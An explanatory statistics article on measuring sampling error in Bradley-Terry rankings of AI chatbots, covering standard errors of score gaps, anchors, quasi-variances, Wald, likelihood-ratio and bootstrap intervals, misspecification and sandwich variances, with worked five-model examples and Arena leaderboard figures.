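# Confidence Intervals and Multiple Testing for Score Gaps in Bradley-Terry Model Rankings

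## Bradley-Terry scores, ranks and sampling error

The Bradley-Terry model turns the results of paired comparisons into one score for each competitor. Public leaderboards use it to rank chatbots from the votes of judges, who read answers from two models and choose the one they prefer. Each score is estimated from a finite number of votes, so the gap between any two scores contains sampling error, and a list of many models contains many gaps. Confidence intervals and corrections for multiple testing help to separate gaps that reflect a real difference between models from gaps that could be due to chance.

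On 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard of Arena (2026), a website where visitors vote between answers from two anonymous models, covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon ranked first and second, with 1,527 and 1,520 points. In the category for software and IT services, Arena (2026) had the leader 1 point ahead, at 1,549 to 1,548. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly summary of the rankings, described the two overall leaders as close because the 7-point gap lay within the confidence intervals, which Arena prints beside the scores. In a snapshot from about the same time, the top two, both Google models, had scores of 1,526 ± 10 after 4,273 votes and 1,522 ± 5 after 20,779. To interpret a 7-point gap, a reader needs to know how large an advantage it represents and how much it could have changed with a different sample of votes.

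### The win probability and the Elo scale

Write sᵢ for the score of model i. The Bradley-Terry model sets the probability that i beats j at

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))),

which is the logistic function of the gap sᵢ − sⱼ. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability climbs towards 1 as the gap grows. The gap equals the natural logarithm of the odds that i beats j, so scores in this form are on the log-odds scale. An older way of writing the same model gives each competitor a positive strength πᵢ = e^(sᵢ) and sets the probability at πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

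*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the formula to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1928 in work on chess. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. The main alternative, the Thurstone-Mosteller model, replaces the logistic curve with one based on the normal distribution, and the two usually give very similar fits.

The Bradley-Terry model gives each competitor a single score, which is a strong simplification because it forces odds to multiply along a chain. If i beats j at odds of 2 to 1 and j beats k at odds of 3 to 1, then i must beat k at odds of 6 to 1. A leaderboard can therefore rate two models that have never met, using their results against others. The rule also excludes cycles in which i is favoured over j, j over k, and k over i.

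Leaderboards usually print scores in Elo points, the unit of chess ratings, in which a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. To convert a natural log-odds score, multiply it by 400/ln 10, about 173.7, and add a constant. Arena says it multiplies by 400, the correct factor for base-10 log-odds, and adds 1,000. The conversion doesn't change the win probabilities, and their formula becomes 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)). The higher-scoring model then wins 51.4% of battles at a gap of 10 points, 53.6% at 25 points and 64.0% at 100 points. Near an even match, 7 points correspond to about one percentage point of win rate. Gemini 4 Carbon's estimated lead over Gemini 4 Argon, if exact, corresponds to 51 wins in every 100 battles between them.

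Arena at first used both the Elo system and its unit. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post by the group that launched the site, explains why the method changed. Elo updates a rating after every game and gives recent games more weight, which suits players whose strength changes over time. Most AI models stay the same between votes, and a leaderboard can use the whole history of battles. LMSYS therefore moved to a Bradley-Terry fit, in which the order of the battles has no effect, and got more stable ratings and intervals that were wider for new models with few votes. Because the fit assumes fixed strength, LMSYS also split OpenAI's GPT-4 into its March and June 2023 versions, which scored 1,201 and 1,152. Arena's *FAQ* still gives Bradley-Terry as the ranking method.

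### Fitting by maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood estimation picks the scores under which the observed votes would have been most probable. With wᵢⱼ for the number of times i beat j, the quantity to maximise is the log-likelihood

ℓ(s) = Σ wᵢⱼ log P(i beats j),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of models. For two models the answer has a closed form: the estimated gap is the logarithm of wins over losses. A record of 214 wins and 186 losses gives log(214/186) = 0.140, or about 24 Elo points. With more models a computer finds the maximum by iteration.

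At the maximum of the likelihood, each model's expected number of wins under the fitted probabilities equals the number it actually won. For a given schedule of battles, the fit depends on the votes only through each model's total wins. The formula does not cover ties, so LMSYS counted each one as half a win and half a loss.

Adding the same constant to every score leaves every gap and win probability unchanged. The votes therefore determine only the gaps, and the fit needs an anchor to set the level of the scale. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, describe the two usual choices, which are to fix one reference model's score at zero or to make all the scores sum to zero. The choice doesn't affect the gaps, but it does affect the apparent precision of the individual scores. Wu and colleagues proved that the sum-to-zero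 anchor gives the smallest total variance, and they found that a poorly chosen reference model can add uncertainty to all the other scores. A score of 1,527 has meaning only relative to its anchor, so scores from two leaderboards with different anchors are not comparable.

### When finite estimates exist

Sometimes the likelihood has no maximum. If a new model has won all of its first 12 battles, the likelihood keeps rising as the model's score rises, so no finite score maximizes it. L. R. Ford Jr. showed in 1957 that a unique finite solution exists exactly when, for every division of the models into two groups, some model in each group has beaten some model in the other.

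The condition can also be stated using a graph with an arrow from the winner to the loser of every battle. It holds exactly when a path of arrows leads from every model to every other, a property that Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, and other writers call strong connectivity. When the condition fails, as Wu and colleagues explain, one group of models has either never met the rest or met them and never won. The votes then cannot measure the distance between the groups, which Wu and colleagues recommend analysing separately.

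The comparison graph, which records only which models have met, must be connected, but Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, point out that this is not enough. They also note that one can check Ford's condition only after seeing the results. Before the votes come in, one can still bound the risk of failure. Han, Lu and Xu (2026), in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model*, consider n models on a connected graph with at least L battles in every pair that meets. The chance of a finite fit is then at least

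1 − n(n − 1) (κ/(1 + κ))^L,

where κ is the ratio of the largest strength π to the smallest. For five models spread over 123 Elo points, κ is about 2.03. The bound guarantees a finite fit with probability 64% at 10 battles per pair and 99.3% at 20. Non-existence is mainly a problem for newcomers and for very one-sided match-ups, and IT之家 notes that Arena lists a new model only after it has collected a certain number of votes.

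### A five-model example

In this example, five models, A to E, have fitted scores of 1050, 1025, 1013, 985 and 927, anchored to an average of 1000. The models form 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs. Each pair has 400 battles, for a total of 4,000 battles and 1,600 per model. The scores correspond to about 941, 870, 837, 757 and 595 wins, respectively.

| Pair | Gap in Elo points | Gap in log-odds | Modelled win rate of the first |
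|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 25 | 0.144 | 53.6% |
| A–C | 37 | 0.213 | 55.3% |
| A–D | 65 | 0.374 | 59.2% |
| A–E | 123 | 0.708 | 67.0% |
| B–C | 12 | 0.069 | 51.7% |
| B–D | 40 | 0.230 | 55.7% |
| B–E | 98 | 0.564 | 63.7% |
| C–D | 28 | 0.161 | 54.0% |
| C–E | 86 | 0.495 | 62.1% |
| D–E | 58 | 0.334 | 58.3% |

Votes give more precise estimates of these gaps when there are more battles and the models are more evenly matched. In the variance formula of Wu and colleagues, each battle contributes information of p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first model wins. This quantity peaks at 0.25 for an even match and shrinks as the result becomes more predictable. In the example, it ranges from 0.22 for A against E to 0.25 for B against C. Rounding it to 0.25 for every pair gives each pair a weight of 400 × 0.25 = 100.

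### Standard errors, intervals and p-values

The five scores are estimates. A model's true score is the value its estimate would approach as more votes were collected from the same population of judges and prompts. Sampling error is the difference between the estimate and the true score.

The modelled win rate of 53.6% corresponds to about 214 wins for A in 400 direct battles with B. If the two models were equally strong, A's wins would average 200, with a standard deviation of 10, so a surplus of 14 wins would not be unusual.

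The standard error of an estimate is its standard deviation over imagined repetitions of the data collection. For A's observed win rate of 214/400, or 53.5%, it is √(0.535 × 0.465 / 400), about 2.5 percentage points. A confidence interval extends a fixed number of standard errors, called the critical value, on each side of the estimate. When the errors are normally distributed, a critical value of 1.96 gives a 95% interval, here from 48.6% to 58.4%. Over many repetitions, 95% of intervals constructed this way contain the true value.

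The p-value is the probability of a result at least as far from even as the one observed, in either direction, if A and B were equally strong. For 214 wins in 400, it is about 0.16. It is not the probability that A and B are equally strong, and a large p-value does not show that they are. Here, the interval extends to a win rate of 58.4%, which would correspond to a gap of 59 Elo points.

The fitted gap between A and B also uses their results against C, D and E, so its standard error is smaller than these 400 direct battles alone would give.

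Using 1.96 assumes that the errors in fitted scores are close to normal. Wu and colleagues proved that the errors approach a normal distribution as the number of judges grows and the set of models stays fixed. *Uncertainty Quantification in the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Gao, Shen and Zhang, 2022) proves a similar result for when the number of competitors grows and each meets only a small share of the others. Arena, then called LMArena, published its fitting code as an open-source package, Arena-Rank, which computes 95% intervals from a closed formula.

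Han and colleagues measured how often such intervals contain the true gap. They fitted scores to 124,005 professional tennis matches among 1,076 players, treated those scores as true, and simulated new results 1,000 times. For nine pairs of players, four of which had never met, the 95% interval contained the true gap in 93.6% to 96.4% of the simulations. The approximation can fail when the data are both sparse and uneven. In another simulation, with 8,192 competitors and at most one comparison per pair, Han and colleagues gave 20 competitors many more opponents than the rest. Estimates of the gaps among those 20 became more accurate, but their 95% intervals contained the true gap well under 95% of the time.

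### True rank

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng et al., 2024) defines a model's true rank as one plus the number of models with strictly higher true scores, so tied models share a rank. If B and C had equal true scores, with A above them and D and E below, B and C would both have rank 2, and D, the next highest, would have rank 4.

Sorting the fitted scores gives estimated ranks, which in the example run from 1 for A to 5 for E. Arena lists this order as a "raw rank", with no ties, next to a "rank spread" that allows for error in the scores. Where scores are close together, small changes in them can alter the estimated ranks. On Arena's board of 22 November 2026, the models in seventh to tenth place had scores of 1,503, 1,502, 1,502 and 1,501, so a rise of 3 points would have moved the tenth model past the other three. The model in first place could have lost 6 points and stayed first.

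## The standard error of a gap between two scores

The standard error of A's 25-point lead over B must account for their direct battles and their results against C, D and E. The standard errors of the two scores are not enough to compute it, because a single fit produces both scores and their errors are correlated.

For any two estimates, the variance (the square of the standard error) of their difference is

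Var(ŝᵢ − ŝⱼ) = Var(ŝᵢ) + Var(ŝⱼ) − 2 Cov(ŝᵢ, ŝⱼ),

where the hats mark fitted scores. The covariance is positive when the two errors tend to have the same sign and negative when they tend to have opposite signs. A positive covariance makes the gap more precise than the separate errors suggest, and a negative one makes it less precise.

### From the likelihood to the variance

The variances and covariances all come from the shape of the log-likelihood around its maximum. If the likelihood drops steeply as a gap moves away from its fitted value, the votes determine that gap precisely. For a pair with mᵢⱼ battles, in each of which i has a modelled chance pᵢⱼ of winning, the total information, or weight, is

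cᵢⱼ = mᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ).

The information matrix H has one row and one column per model, and its entries come from these weights. The entry for two different models i and j is −cᵢⱼ. The diagonal entry for model i is the sum of its weights with all its opponents.

Every row of H adds up to zero, because adding a constant to all the scores leaves the likelihood unchanged. A matrix with this property has no ordinary inverse. Its pseudo-inverse, written H†, reverses the effect of H on differences between scores and sets the common shift to zero. Wu and colleagues proved that H† is the large-sample covariance matrix of the fitted scores when the anchor makes them sum to zero. The variance of a gap is then

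Var(ŝᵢ − ŝⱼ) = H†ᵢᵢ + H†ⱼⱼ − 2H†ᵢⱼ = xᵀH†x,

where x is a column of numbers with 1 in position i, −1 in position j and 0 elsewhere.

In the example, all ten pairs have a weight of 100, so H has 400 on the diagonal and −100 everywhere else. Its pseudo-inverse has 0.0016 on the diagonal and −0.0004 elsewhere. The covariances are negative because the scores have a fixed average, so overestimating one model's score lowers the others on average. Every gap has a variance of 0.0016 + 0.0016 + 0.0008 = 0.004, or 2/(5 × 100). The standard error is 0.063 on the log-odds scale, or 11.0 Elo points. The unrounded weights, which range from 88 to 100, would give standard errors between 11.1 and 11.4 points.

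A 95% interval for the gap between A and B is therefore 25 ± 21.5 points, or about 3 to 47. Using only the 400 direct battles gives a variance of 1/100 and a standard error of 17.4 points, so the interval widens to about −9 to 59 and includes zero.

### Gap variance as electrical resistance

H is a graph Laplacian, the same matrix that describes a network of electrical resistors. Han and colleagues build their analysis on this correspondence. Each model is a terminal, and each compared pair is a resistor with conductance cᵢⱼ and resistance 1/cᵢⱼ.

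Suppose one unit of current enters at terminal i and leaves at terminal j. At every other terminal, the current flowing in must equal the current flowing out. By Ohm's law, the current in a wire equals its conductance times the voltage difference between its ends. Together these rules give Hv = x, where v lists the voltages. The solution is v = H†x, so the voltage difference between i and j is xᵀH†x. Physicists call this the effective resistance between the two terminals, and it is the same expression as the variance of the gap.

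In the example, a wire with resistance 0.01 joins A and B directly. Three other routes also join them, one through each of C, D and E, and each has two wires in series with a total resistance of 0.02. By symmetry, C, D and E have the same voltage, so no current flows among them and the four routes act in parallel. Their conductances add up to 100 + 50 + 50 + 50 = 250, so the variance is 1/250 = 0.004.

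Of the one unit of current, the direct wire carries 0.4 and each of the three indirect routes carries 0.2. The fitted gap closely approximates an average of four estimates, with these currents as the weights. One estimate is the observed log-odds between A and B, and the other three are the sums of the observed log-odds along the indirect routes. Battles against third models thus supply 60% of the evidence on A and B. The full schedule gives as precise an estimate as 1,000 direct battles would.

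With K models and the same weight c for every pair, the gap variance is 2/(Kc), and direct battles between the two models supply 2/K of the information about the gap. With 100 models, that share is 2%. The other 98% comes from indirect comparisons through other models, which rely on the rule that odds multiply along a chain. The variance formula does not account for failures of that rule.

Adding battles anywhere in the network never raises the effective resistance between two terminals, a result known as Rayleigh's monotonicity principle. Extra battles between C and D therefore cannot increase the standard error of the gap between A and B, but they may not reduce it either. If C and D had 800 battles instead of 400, the standard error for A and B would still be 11.0 points, because no current flows between C and D when it enters at A and leaves at B.

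### A newcomer with a single opponent

Suppose a sixth model, F, has had 400 battles against A, with about as many wins as losses, and none against any other model. The only path between F and A is their direct wire, so their gap has a variance of 0.01 and a standard error of 17.4 points. F and B have never met and are connected only through A. Resistances in series add, so the gap between F and B has a variance of 0.01 + 0.004 = 0.014 and a standard error of 20.6 points. The gap between A and B keeps its standard error of 11.0 points because F adds no new path between them.

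Further battles among A to E would shrink the 0.004 but not change the 0.01, so the standard error for F against B would stay above 17.4 points however many were added. Spreading F's 400 battles evenly, with 80 against each of the five, would have helped more. The error for F against each of them would then be 18.7 points, which is slightly worse for A and better for the other four.

### Anchors and the errors of single scores

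The standard error printed beside a single score is always the error of the gap between that model and whatever the anchor fixes. This gap is the model's distance from the average if the anchor fixes the average, or from A if the anchor fixes A. The table gives standard errors in Elo points for the example with F attached to A.

| Anchor | A | B, C, D or E | F | Gap between any two of A to E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
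| Average of A to E | 6.9 | 6.9 | 18.7 | 11.0 |
| Score of A | 0 | 11.0 | 17.4 | 11.0 |
| Score of F | 17.4 | 20.6 | 0 | 11.0 |

The standard error of a gap depends on the covariance between the two scores' errors as well as on their individual sizes. Taking the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors leaves out this covariance. For B against C, that calculation gives 9.8 points when the anchor is the average and 15.5 points when it is A, but the correct figure is 11.0 in both cases. The first result is too low because the omitted covariance is negative, and the second is too high because it is positive, since any error in A's position shifts B and C together. The two Google models at the top of Arena's board had margins of ±10 and ±5, which combine to ±11 for the gap only if the two errors are uncorrelated.

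Standard errors of single scores increase most when the reference model is poorly measured. Measuring K scores against a single reference model instead of the average raises their total variance by K times the variance of the reference model's score, as measured against the average. In the five-model example, this doubles the total from 0.008 to 0.016.

Wu and colleagues show a more severe case with a March 2020 survey, in which 52 respondents at Carnegie Mellon University made 750 choices between 21 online activities. The software used the first activity on its list, "Virtual Meeting", as the reference, although it had appeared in only 8 comparisons. Every other activity then had a very wide interval. When Wu and colleagues made the scores sum to zero instead, Virtual Meeting had a wide interval and most of the other intervals became narrow.

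The anchor also determines which hypothesis a software package tests by default. *Modelling rankings in R* (2018), a paper on the package PlackettLuce, analyses a taste test of six brands of chocolate pudding. With brand 1 as the reference, brand 6 has a score of 0.377, a standard error of 0.192 and a p-value just below 0.05. With the average brand as the reference, it has a score of 0.201, a standard error of 0.127 and a p-value of 0.11. Both results are correct, because the first p-value tests whether brand 6 differs from brand 1 and the second tests whether it differs from the average.

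### Quasi-variances

A board of 427 models has 90,951 gaps, far too many to print with an error for each. Quasi-variances are an attempt to publish one error per model instead. The method assigns each model a number qᵢ, chosen so that

qᵢ + qⱼ ≈ Var(ŝᵢ − ŝⱼ)

for every pair. Readers can then combine any two models' errors as if they were independent, and the choice of anchor no longer matters.

The approximation is exact in the five-model example. Each model has a quasi-variance of 0.002 and a quasi standard error of 7.8 points, and combining two of these standard errors gives 11.0 points for the gap. For the puddings, *Modelling rankings in R* reports that the approximation gives every gap's standard error to within 0.8%. *Concept-Guided Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Pairwise Comparison Scoring of Texts* (Wu, Tucker and colleagues, 2023) used quasi-variances for a Bradley-Terry ranking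 of tweets. GPT-3.5 judged which of two tweets showed more aversion to a political party. The ordinary standard errors all referred to one arbitrary reference tweet.

Quasi-variances become less accurate when some pairs share much more evidence than others. With F attached to A, the gaps among B, C, D and E fix the quasi-variance of each of those models at 0.002, and the gap between A and B then fixes A's at 0.002 too. F would need a quasi-variance of 0.008 to match its gap to A but 0.012 to match its gap to B. A common method minimises the squared error in the logarithm of qᵢ + qⱼ over all pairs. Here it gives standard errors of about 19.8 points for the gap between F and A and 19.9 for the gap between F and B, where the correct values are 17.4 and 20.6. Firth and de Menezes (2004), in *Quasi-variances*, stress the need to control such relative errors and give bounds on them. A leaderboard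 that publishes quasi-variances could also print the largest relative error.

### Wald, likelihood-ratio and bootstrap intervals

The intervals so far are Wald intervals, which extend 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. They require fitting the model only once, but they assume that the log-likelihood is close to a parabola around its maximum.

A likelihood-ratio interval uses the actual shape of the log-likelihood curve. To compute it, the analyst fixes the gap at a trial value, refits all the other scores and records how far the log-likelihood drops from its maximum. The 95% interval contains every trial value with a drop of less than 1.92, which is half the 95% point of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom.

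A bootstrap interval for the gap comes from refitting the model to resampled data. Each resample draws battles with replacement from the recorded ones until it is as large as the original dataset, and each refit gives a new estimate of the gap. After, say, 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of these estimates form the interval. Each refit estimates both scores together, so the interval accounts for their covariance. Subtracting separate bootstrap intervals for the two scores loses that information.

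When there are many battles and the results are fairly even, the methods give nearly the same interval. For 214 wins in 400 direct battles, the endpoints of the Wald and likelihood-ratio intervals differ by about a tenth of an Elo point.

The Wald and likelihood-ratio intervals disagree when there are few battles. A model that has won 10 of 12 battles against one opponent has an estimated lead of 280 points, with a Wald interval from 16 to 543 points and a likelihood-ratio interval from 48 to 605. The likelihood-ratio interval extends further upwards because 12 battles provide little evidence against a very large lead. Bootstrap resampling also becomes unreliable with so few battles. If the record is 11 wins and 1 loss, the loss is absent from 35% of bootstrap samples, and the estimated gap in those samples is infinite.

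The Wald method works poorly when one model is almost certain to win, even in larger samples. A battle that one model wins with probability 99% provides about 4% as much information as an even battle. The standard error can therefore grow faster than the estimated gap as a record becomes more one-sided. A model with 95 wins in 100 battles has an estimated gap 6.4 standard errors from zero. With 99 wins, the gap is only 4.6 standard errors from zero, although the evidence of superiority is stronger. The likelihood-ratio method doesn't have this problem.

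*Modelling rankings in R* notes that when a model has won every battle, its estimated score and standard error are both infinite. No Wald interval exists in that case. A likelihood-ratio interval still has a finite lower limit, which is 304 points for 12 wins in 12 battles. However, the chi-squared threshold is inaccurate in a sample this small, and an exact binomial calculation with 2.5% in each tail gives a lower limit of only 178 points.

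A common remedy for infinite scores is a ridge penalty, which subtracts (λ/2)Σsᵢ² from the log-likelihood and so pulls every score towards zero. In the five-model example, a penalty with λ = 1 shrinks the gap between A and E by only about a quarter of a point. For two models with a record of 12 wins to 0, the penalty determines the estimated gap, which is 393 points with λ = 1 and 706 points with λ = 0.1. Bias-reduced maximum likelihood, which produced the tweet scores above, gives 559 points. In this case it is equivalent to adding half a win and half a loss to the record.

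The intervals around such estimates also depend on the penalty. With λ = 1, a Wald interval based on the penalised likelihood runs from 117 to 669 points, although 12 straight wins set no upper limit on the gap. The bootstrap fails because every resample consists of the same 12 wins, so the interval shrinks to the single point 393. An exact interval, or a statement that the lead has no upper limit yet, would describe this record better.

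As the number of models on a board grows, the chi-squared threshold remains valid for testing whether a fixed group of scores are equal to one another, but not for testing whether those scores equal specified numbers.

### When the errors are close to normal

Classical theory assumes a fixed set of models and a growing number of battles in every linked pair. Leaderboards also keep adding models, and each new model adds an unknown score. When the number of unknowns grows with the sample, more data does not always help. In the Neyman-Scott problem, for example, the maximum likelihood estimate never converges to the true value.

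*Asymptotics when the number of parameters tends to infinity* (Simons and Yao, 1999) proves that paired comparisons can avoid this problem under a complete schedule, in which every pair of competitors meets the same fixed number of times. Each new competitor then adds one unknown score and games against all the others. The fitted scores approach the true ones with normal errors, provided that the ratio between the largest and smallest strengths does not grow too fast. With one battle per pair, such a schedule for 427 models would need 90,951 battles.

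Their proof relies on a simple approximation to the inverse of the information matrix. If dᵢ is the total weight of model i's links, the variance of a gap is roughly

1/dᵢ + 1/dⱼ.

For A and B this gives 1/400 + 1/400 = 0.005, 25% more than the exact 0.004. With 100 models and equal weights, the excess would be about 1%. The approximation also shows that the model with fewer battles usually accounts for most of the error in a gap. It can fail when there are few links between models. For F and B it gives 0.0125, below the exact 0.014, because it ignores that all the evidence linking F to B passes through A.

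Few leaderboards have a complete schedule. Gao and colleagues studied random schedules, in which each of the n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs meets with probability p and every pair that meets has the same number of battles, possibly only one. They proved normality when the range of true scores stays bounded and the average number of opponents, about np, grows faster than (log n)^1.5. For n = 427, (log n)^1.5 is about 15, but the theorem is about growth rates and does not set a minimum number of opponents. Earlier proofs required a far denser schedule, with p shrinking more slowly than n^(−1/10).

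Under these conditions, the error in a model's score is approximately its wins minus its expected wins, divided by dᵢ. The errors of any few chosen models become independent in the limit, which justifies adding the variances 1/dᵢ and 1/dⱼ. Gao and colleagues also compared maximum likelihood with a spectral method, which scores models by how often a random walk that tends to move from losers to winners visits them. For every score, the spectral method's large-sample variance is at least as large as that of maximum likelihood. Their results extend to cases where some pairs are more likely to meet than others, but only if the ratio of the highest to the lowest meeting probability stays bounded.

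Han and colleagues removed that restriction in October 2026 and considered any fixed comparison graph. Their result depends on two quantities. One is the effective resistance R between the two models. The other is λ₂, the second-smallest eigenvalue of H, which is small when the network has a bottleneck. In the five-model example λ₂ is 500, and attaching F to A lowers it to 100. With a bounded range of true scores, the error in a gap has a random part of typical size √R and a remainder that is at most of order (log n)²/λ₂. The remainder comes from the curvature of the logistic function and acts as a bias. The error is close to normal when the random part is much larger than the remainder, for which it is enough that

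λ₂²R grows faster than (log n)⁴.

The theorem applies to a pair specified in advance, so it does not cover two models chosen because they ranked highest. The condition can hold for one pair and fail for another in the same network. It is most likely to fail for the pairs with the smallest standard errors, because when R is small the bias is larger relative to the standard error.

An extreme schedule shows the failure clearly. Two models each have m battles against every one of n − 2 others, and no other pairs meet. The two have true scores of log 2 and −log 2, and all the rest have scores of zero. Han and colleagues, who found this example with the help of GPT-6, showed that the error in the gap between the two is approximately

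3Z/√((n − 2)m) + 3/(4m),

where Z is a standard normal variable. More opponents shrink the random term but leave the bias of 3/(4m) unchanged. The bias persists because each opponent's score comes from only 2m battles, and the effects of the errors in those scores do not average out.

With 2,048 models and 100 battles per pair, the standard error is 1.2 Elo points and the bias is 1.3 points, so a nominal 95% interval would contain the true gap about 80% of the time. This bias would hardly affect a gap of 25 points, but it matters when a leaderboard uses very large samples to separate models only a point or two apart.

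Coverage was poor among the 20 favoured competitors in the 8,192-competitor simulation, which is a less artificial case. As Han and colleagues raised each one's chance of meeting any other competitor from 0.8% to 80%, the average error in the gaps among the 20 fell from 59 to 7 Elo points. Coverage for pairs outside the group stayed close to 95%.

The tennis network was also uneven, with 21 to 1,503 matches per player, but the normal approximation still worked. Standard errors for gaps ranged from about 17 to 111 Elo points. For the nine pairs that Han and colleagues examined closely, the average size of the non-normal remainder was 2% to 10% of the standard error, much less than the general bound allows. They suggest that intervals for models that have met very many opponents may need a bias correction, and they leave an exact method to future work.

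## What a gap estimates when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong

The standard errors so far assume that one score per model reproduces the true win probabilities. But a model may do well against one opponent for reasons that do not carry over to others, and then no set of scores fits every pair. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model still produces a gap with an error bar, so a reader needs to know what the gap estimates.

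### The best-fitting scores

Write θᵢⱼ for the true probability that i beats j, averaged over the leaderboard's voters and prompts, and fᵢⱼ for the share of all battles in which i meets j. As votes accumulate, the fitted scores approach the values that maximise

Σ fᵢⱼ [θᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ + (1 − θᵢⱼ) log(1 − pᵢⱼ)],

where the sum runs over all pairs and pᵢⱼ is the modelled probability. These values are the population target. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the target is the set of true scores, whatever the shares. If it fails, the target is the closest Bradley-Terry approximation, and the shares determine what counts as close. Each model's expected wins over the whole schedule still come out right, but the errors for individual pairs can be large and cancel out.

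LMSYS defined Arena's scores this way in 2024, giving every pair an equal share by default. In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), Sargent, Sun and colleagues use the same target and point out that ignoring unequal shares can change the ranking even with unlimited votes.

*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) defines "closest" by least squares instead, choosing the scores whose gaps come nearest to the true log-odds. This gives one-sided pairs more influence, because raising a win rate from 90% to 99% more than doubles its log-odds but adds only 9 wins per 100 battles. The two targets coincide when the Bradley-Terry model is correct.

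### A cycle of three models

Suppose X beats Y in 60% of their battles, Y beats Z in 60% and Z beats X in 60%. No Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce this cycle. The table gives the scores that unlimited votes would produce under four schedules, with the average fixed at 1000.

| Share of battles: X–Y, Y–Z, Z–X | X | Y | Z | Fitted order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 | Three-way tie |
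| 80%, 10%, 10% | 1029 | 971 | 1000 | X, Z, Y |
| 10%, 80%, 10% | 1000 | 1029 | 971 | Y, X, Z |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 971 | 1000 | 1029 | Z, Y, X |

Each model comes first under one schedule and last under another, although the voters' preferences never change. The pair that meets most often has the most influence on the fit. When X and Y play 80% of the battles, the fit gives X a 58.2% chance against Y, close to the true 60%, but gives Y only a 45.9% chance against Z. When Y and Z play 80% of the battles, Y ranks 29 points above X, even though X wins 60% of their battles. More votes narrow the intervals around these different values but do not make the values agree.

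### Giving every pair equal weight

Inverse-probability weighting removes the dependence on the schedule. It divides each battle's term in the log-likelihood by the probability that the leaderboard chose that pair. Under the 80%, 10%, 10% schedule, a battle between X and Y counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times and any other battle counts 10 times. Each pair then has the same total weight, and the target is the three-way tie. LMSYS deliberately concentrated votes on pairs of similar strength, so it proposed this weighting. If the choice of pair depends on earlier votes, the weight must use the probability at the time of the battle.

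Weighting the battles increases the variance. After 3,000 battles under the same schedule, the gap between X and Y has a standard error of about 7 Elo points without weights and 11 with them. An even schedule of 3,000 battles would give 9. The weighted fit relies heavily on the 600 battles that involve Z, which account for 80% of its variance. If the Bradley-Terry model were correct, the weights would add this noise without any benefit.

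Weighting cannot correct for pairs of models that are never compared. The theory behind LMSYS's intervals requires every pair's probability of being selected for comparison to stay above some positive minimum. Arena's votes in November 2026 averaged only about 100 per possible pair, and a pair compared much less often than average would need a very large weight.

Equal weighting is also a convention, and its result depends on which models are on the list. Suppose a leaderboard adds an exact copy of Z to the three-way tie. Z and its copy each beat X in 60% of battles, lose to Y in 60%, and split their own battles evenly. With equal weight for all six pairs, Y now leads X by 35 points, even though neither model has changed and X still beats Y in 60% of their battles.

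### The sandwich variance

The sandwich variance gives a valid standard error for the distance between a fitted gap and its target, whether or not the model is correct. It starts from the residual of each battle,

rₜ = yₜ − pₜ,

where yₜ is 1 if the first model won battle t and 0 if it lost, and pₜ is the fitted probability of a win. A positive residual pushes the first model's score up and the second model's score down.

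The next step is to find out how far each push moves the gap of interest. In the electrical picture, let one unit of current enter at model i and leave at model j, and let vₜ be the voltage difference between the two models in battle t. In a large sample, the error in the gap between i and j is approximately

Σ rₜvₜ.

If the battles are independent, the variance of this sum is the sum of the variances of its terms, which gives the estimate

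Σ rₜ²vₜ².

In matrix form, the covariance of the scores is H†MH†, where M = Σ rₜ²xₜxₜᵀ and xₜ has 1 for the first model in battle t, −1 for the second and 0 elsewhere. The name comes from the H† on each side of M.

When the model is correct, rₜ² averages pₜ(1 − pₜ), so M is close to H and the formula reduces to the earlier H†. In the five-model example, the voltage difference for the gap between A and B is 0.004 across the A–B pair, 0.002 across each of the six pairs that join A or B to C, D or E, and zero across the other three. With 400 battles per pair and an average squared residual of 0.25, the variance is 400 × 0.25 × (0.004² + 6 × 0.002²) = 0.004, as before.

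For independent win-or-loss votes between well-matched models, the sandwich and ordinary formulas give almost the same standard errors even when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. If the fit predicts a 50% win rate and the true rate is 60%, every squared residual is still 0.25, which is the variance the ordinary formula assumes. The difference between the formulas matters when battles carry unequal weights, when ties count as half-wins, or when votes are dependent.

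In a weighted fit, each term rₜvₜ is multiplied by the battle's weight before squaring, and the voltages are computed from the weighted H. The ordinary formula would treat a battle with a weight of 10 as ten separate votes. Tripling all the weights would therefore shrink the ordinary standard error by a factor of √3 without adding any data, but it would not change the sandwich standard error.

The sandwich estimator corrects the error bar but does not change what the score means. After 3 million unweighted battles under the 80%, 10%, 10% schedule, the interval for X's lead over Y is about 58 ± 0.4 points, which is correct for the target under that schedule. Under the schedule that favours Y and Z, an equally valid interval would put Y ahead by 29 points.

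In 2024, LMSYS compared sandwich intervals with a version of the bootstrap on 213,576 past votes and on simulated votes. The two kinds of interval often looked the same. The sandwich intervals were wider in small samples but more stable, and LMSYS chose them because they were narrower in large samples. The simulations drew independent votes from a Bradley-Terry model, so they did not test either method with dependent votes or a wrong model.

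### Where Arena votes depart from the model

The rule that odds multiply along a chain follows from Luce's choice axiom, which holds that the odds between two options do not depend on the other options available. Economists have long expected the axiom to fail for near-copies. A person choosing between two recordings of the same piece of music compares only the few details that differ, so even a slightly better recording may win most of the time.

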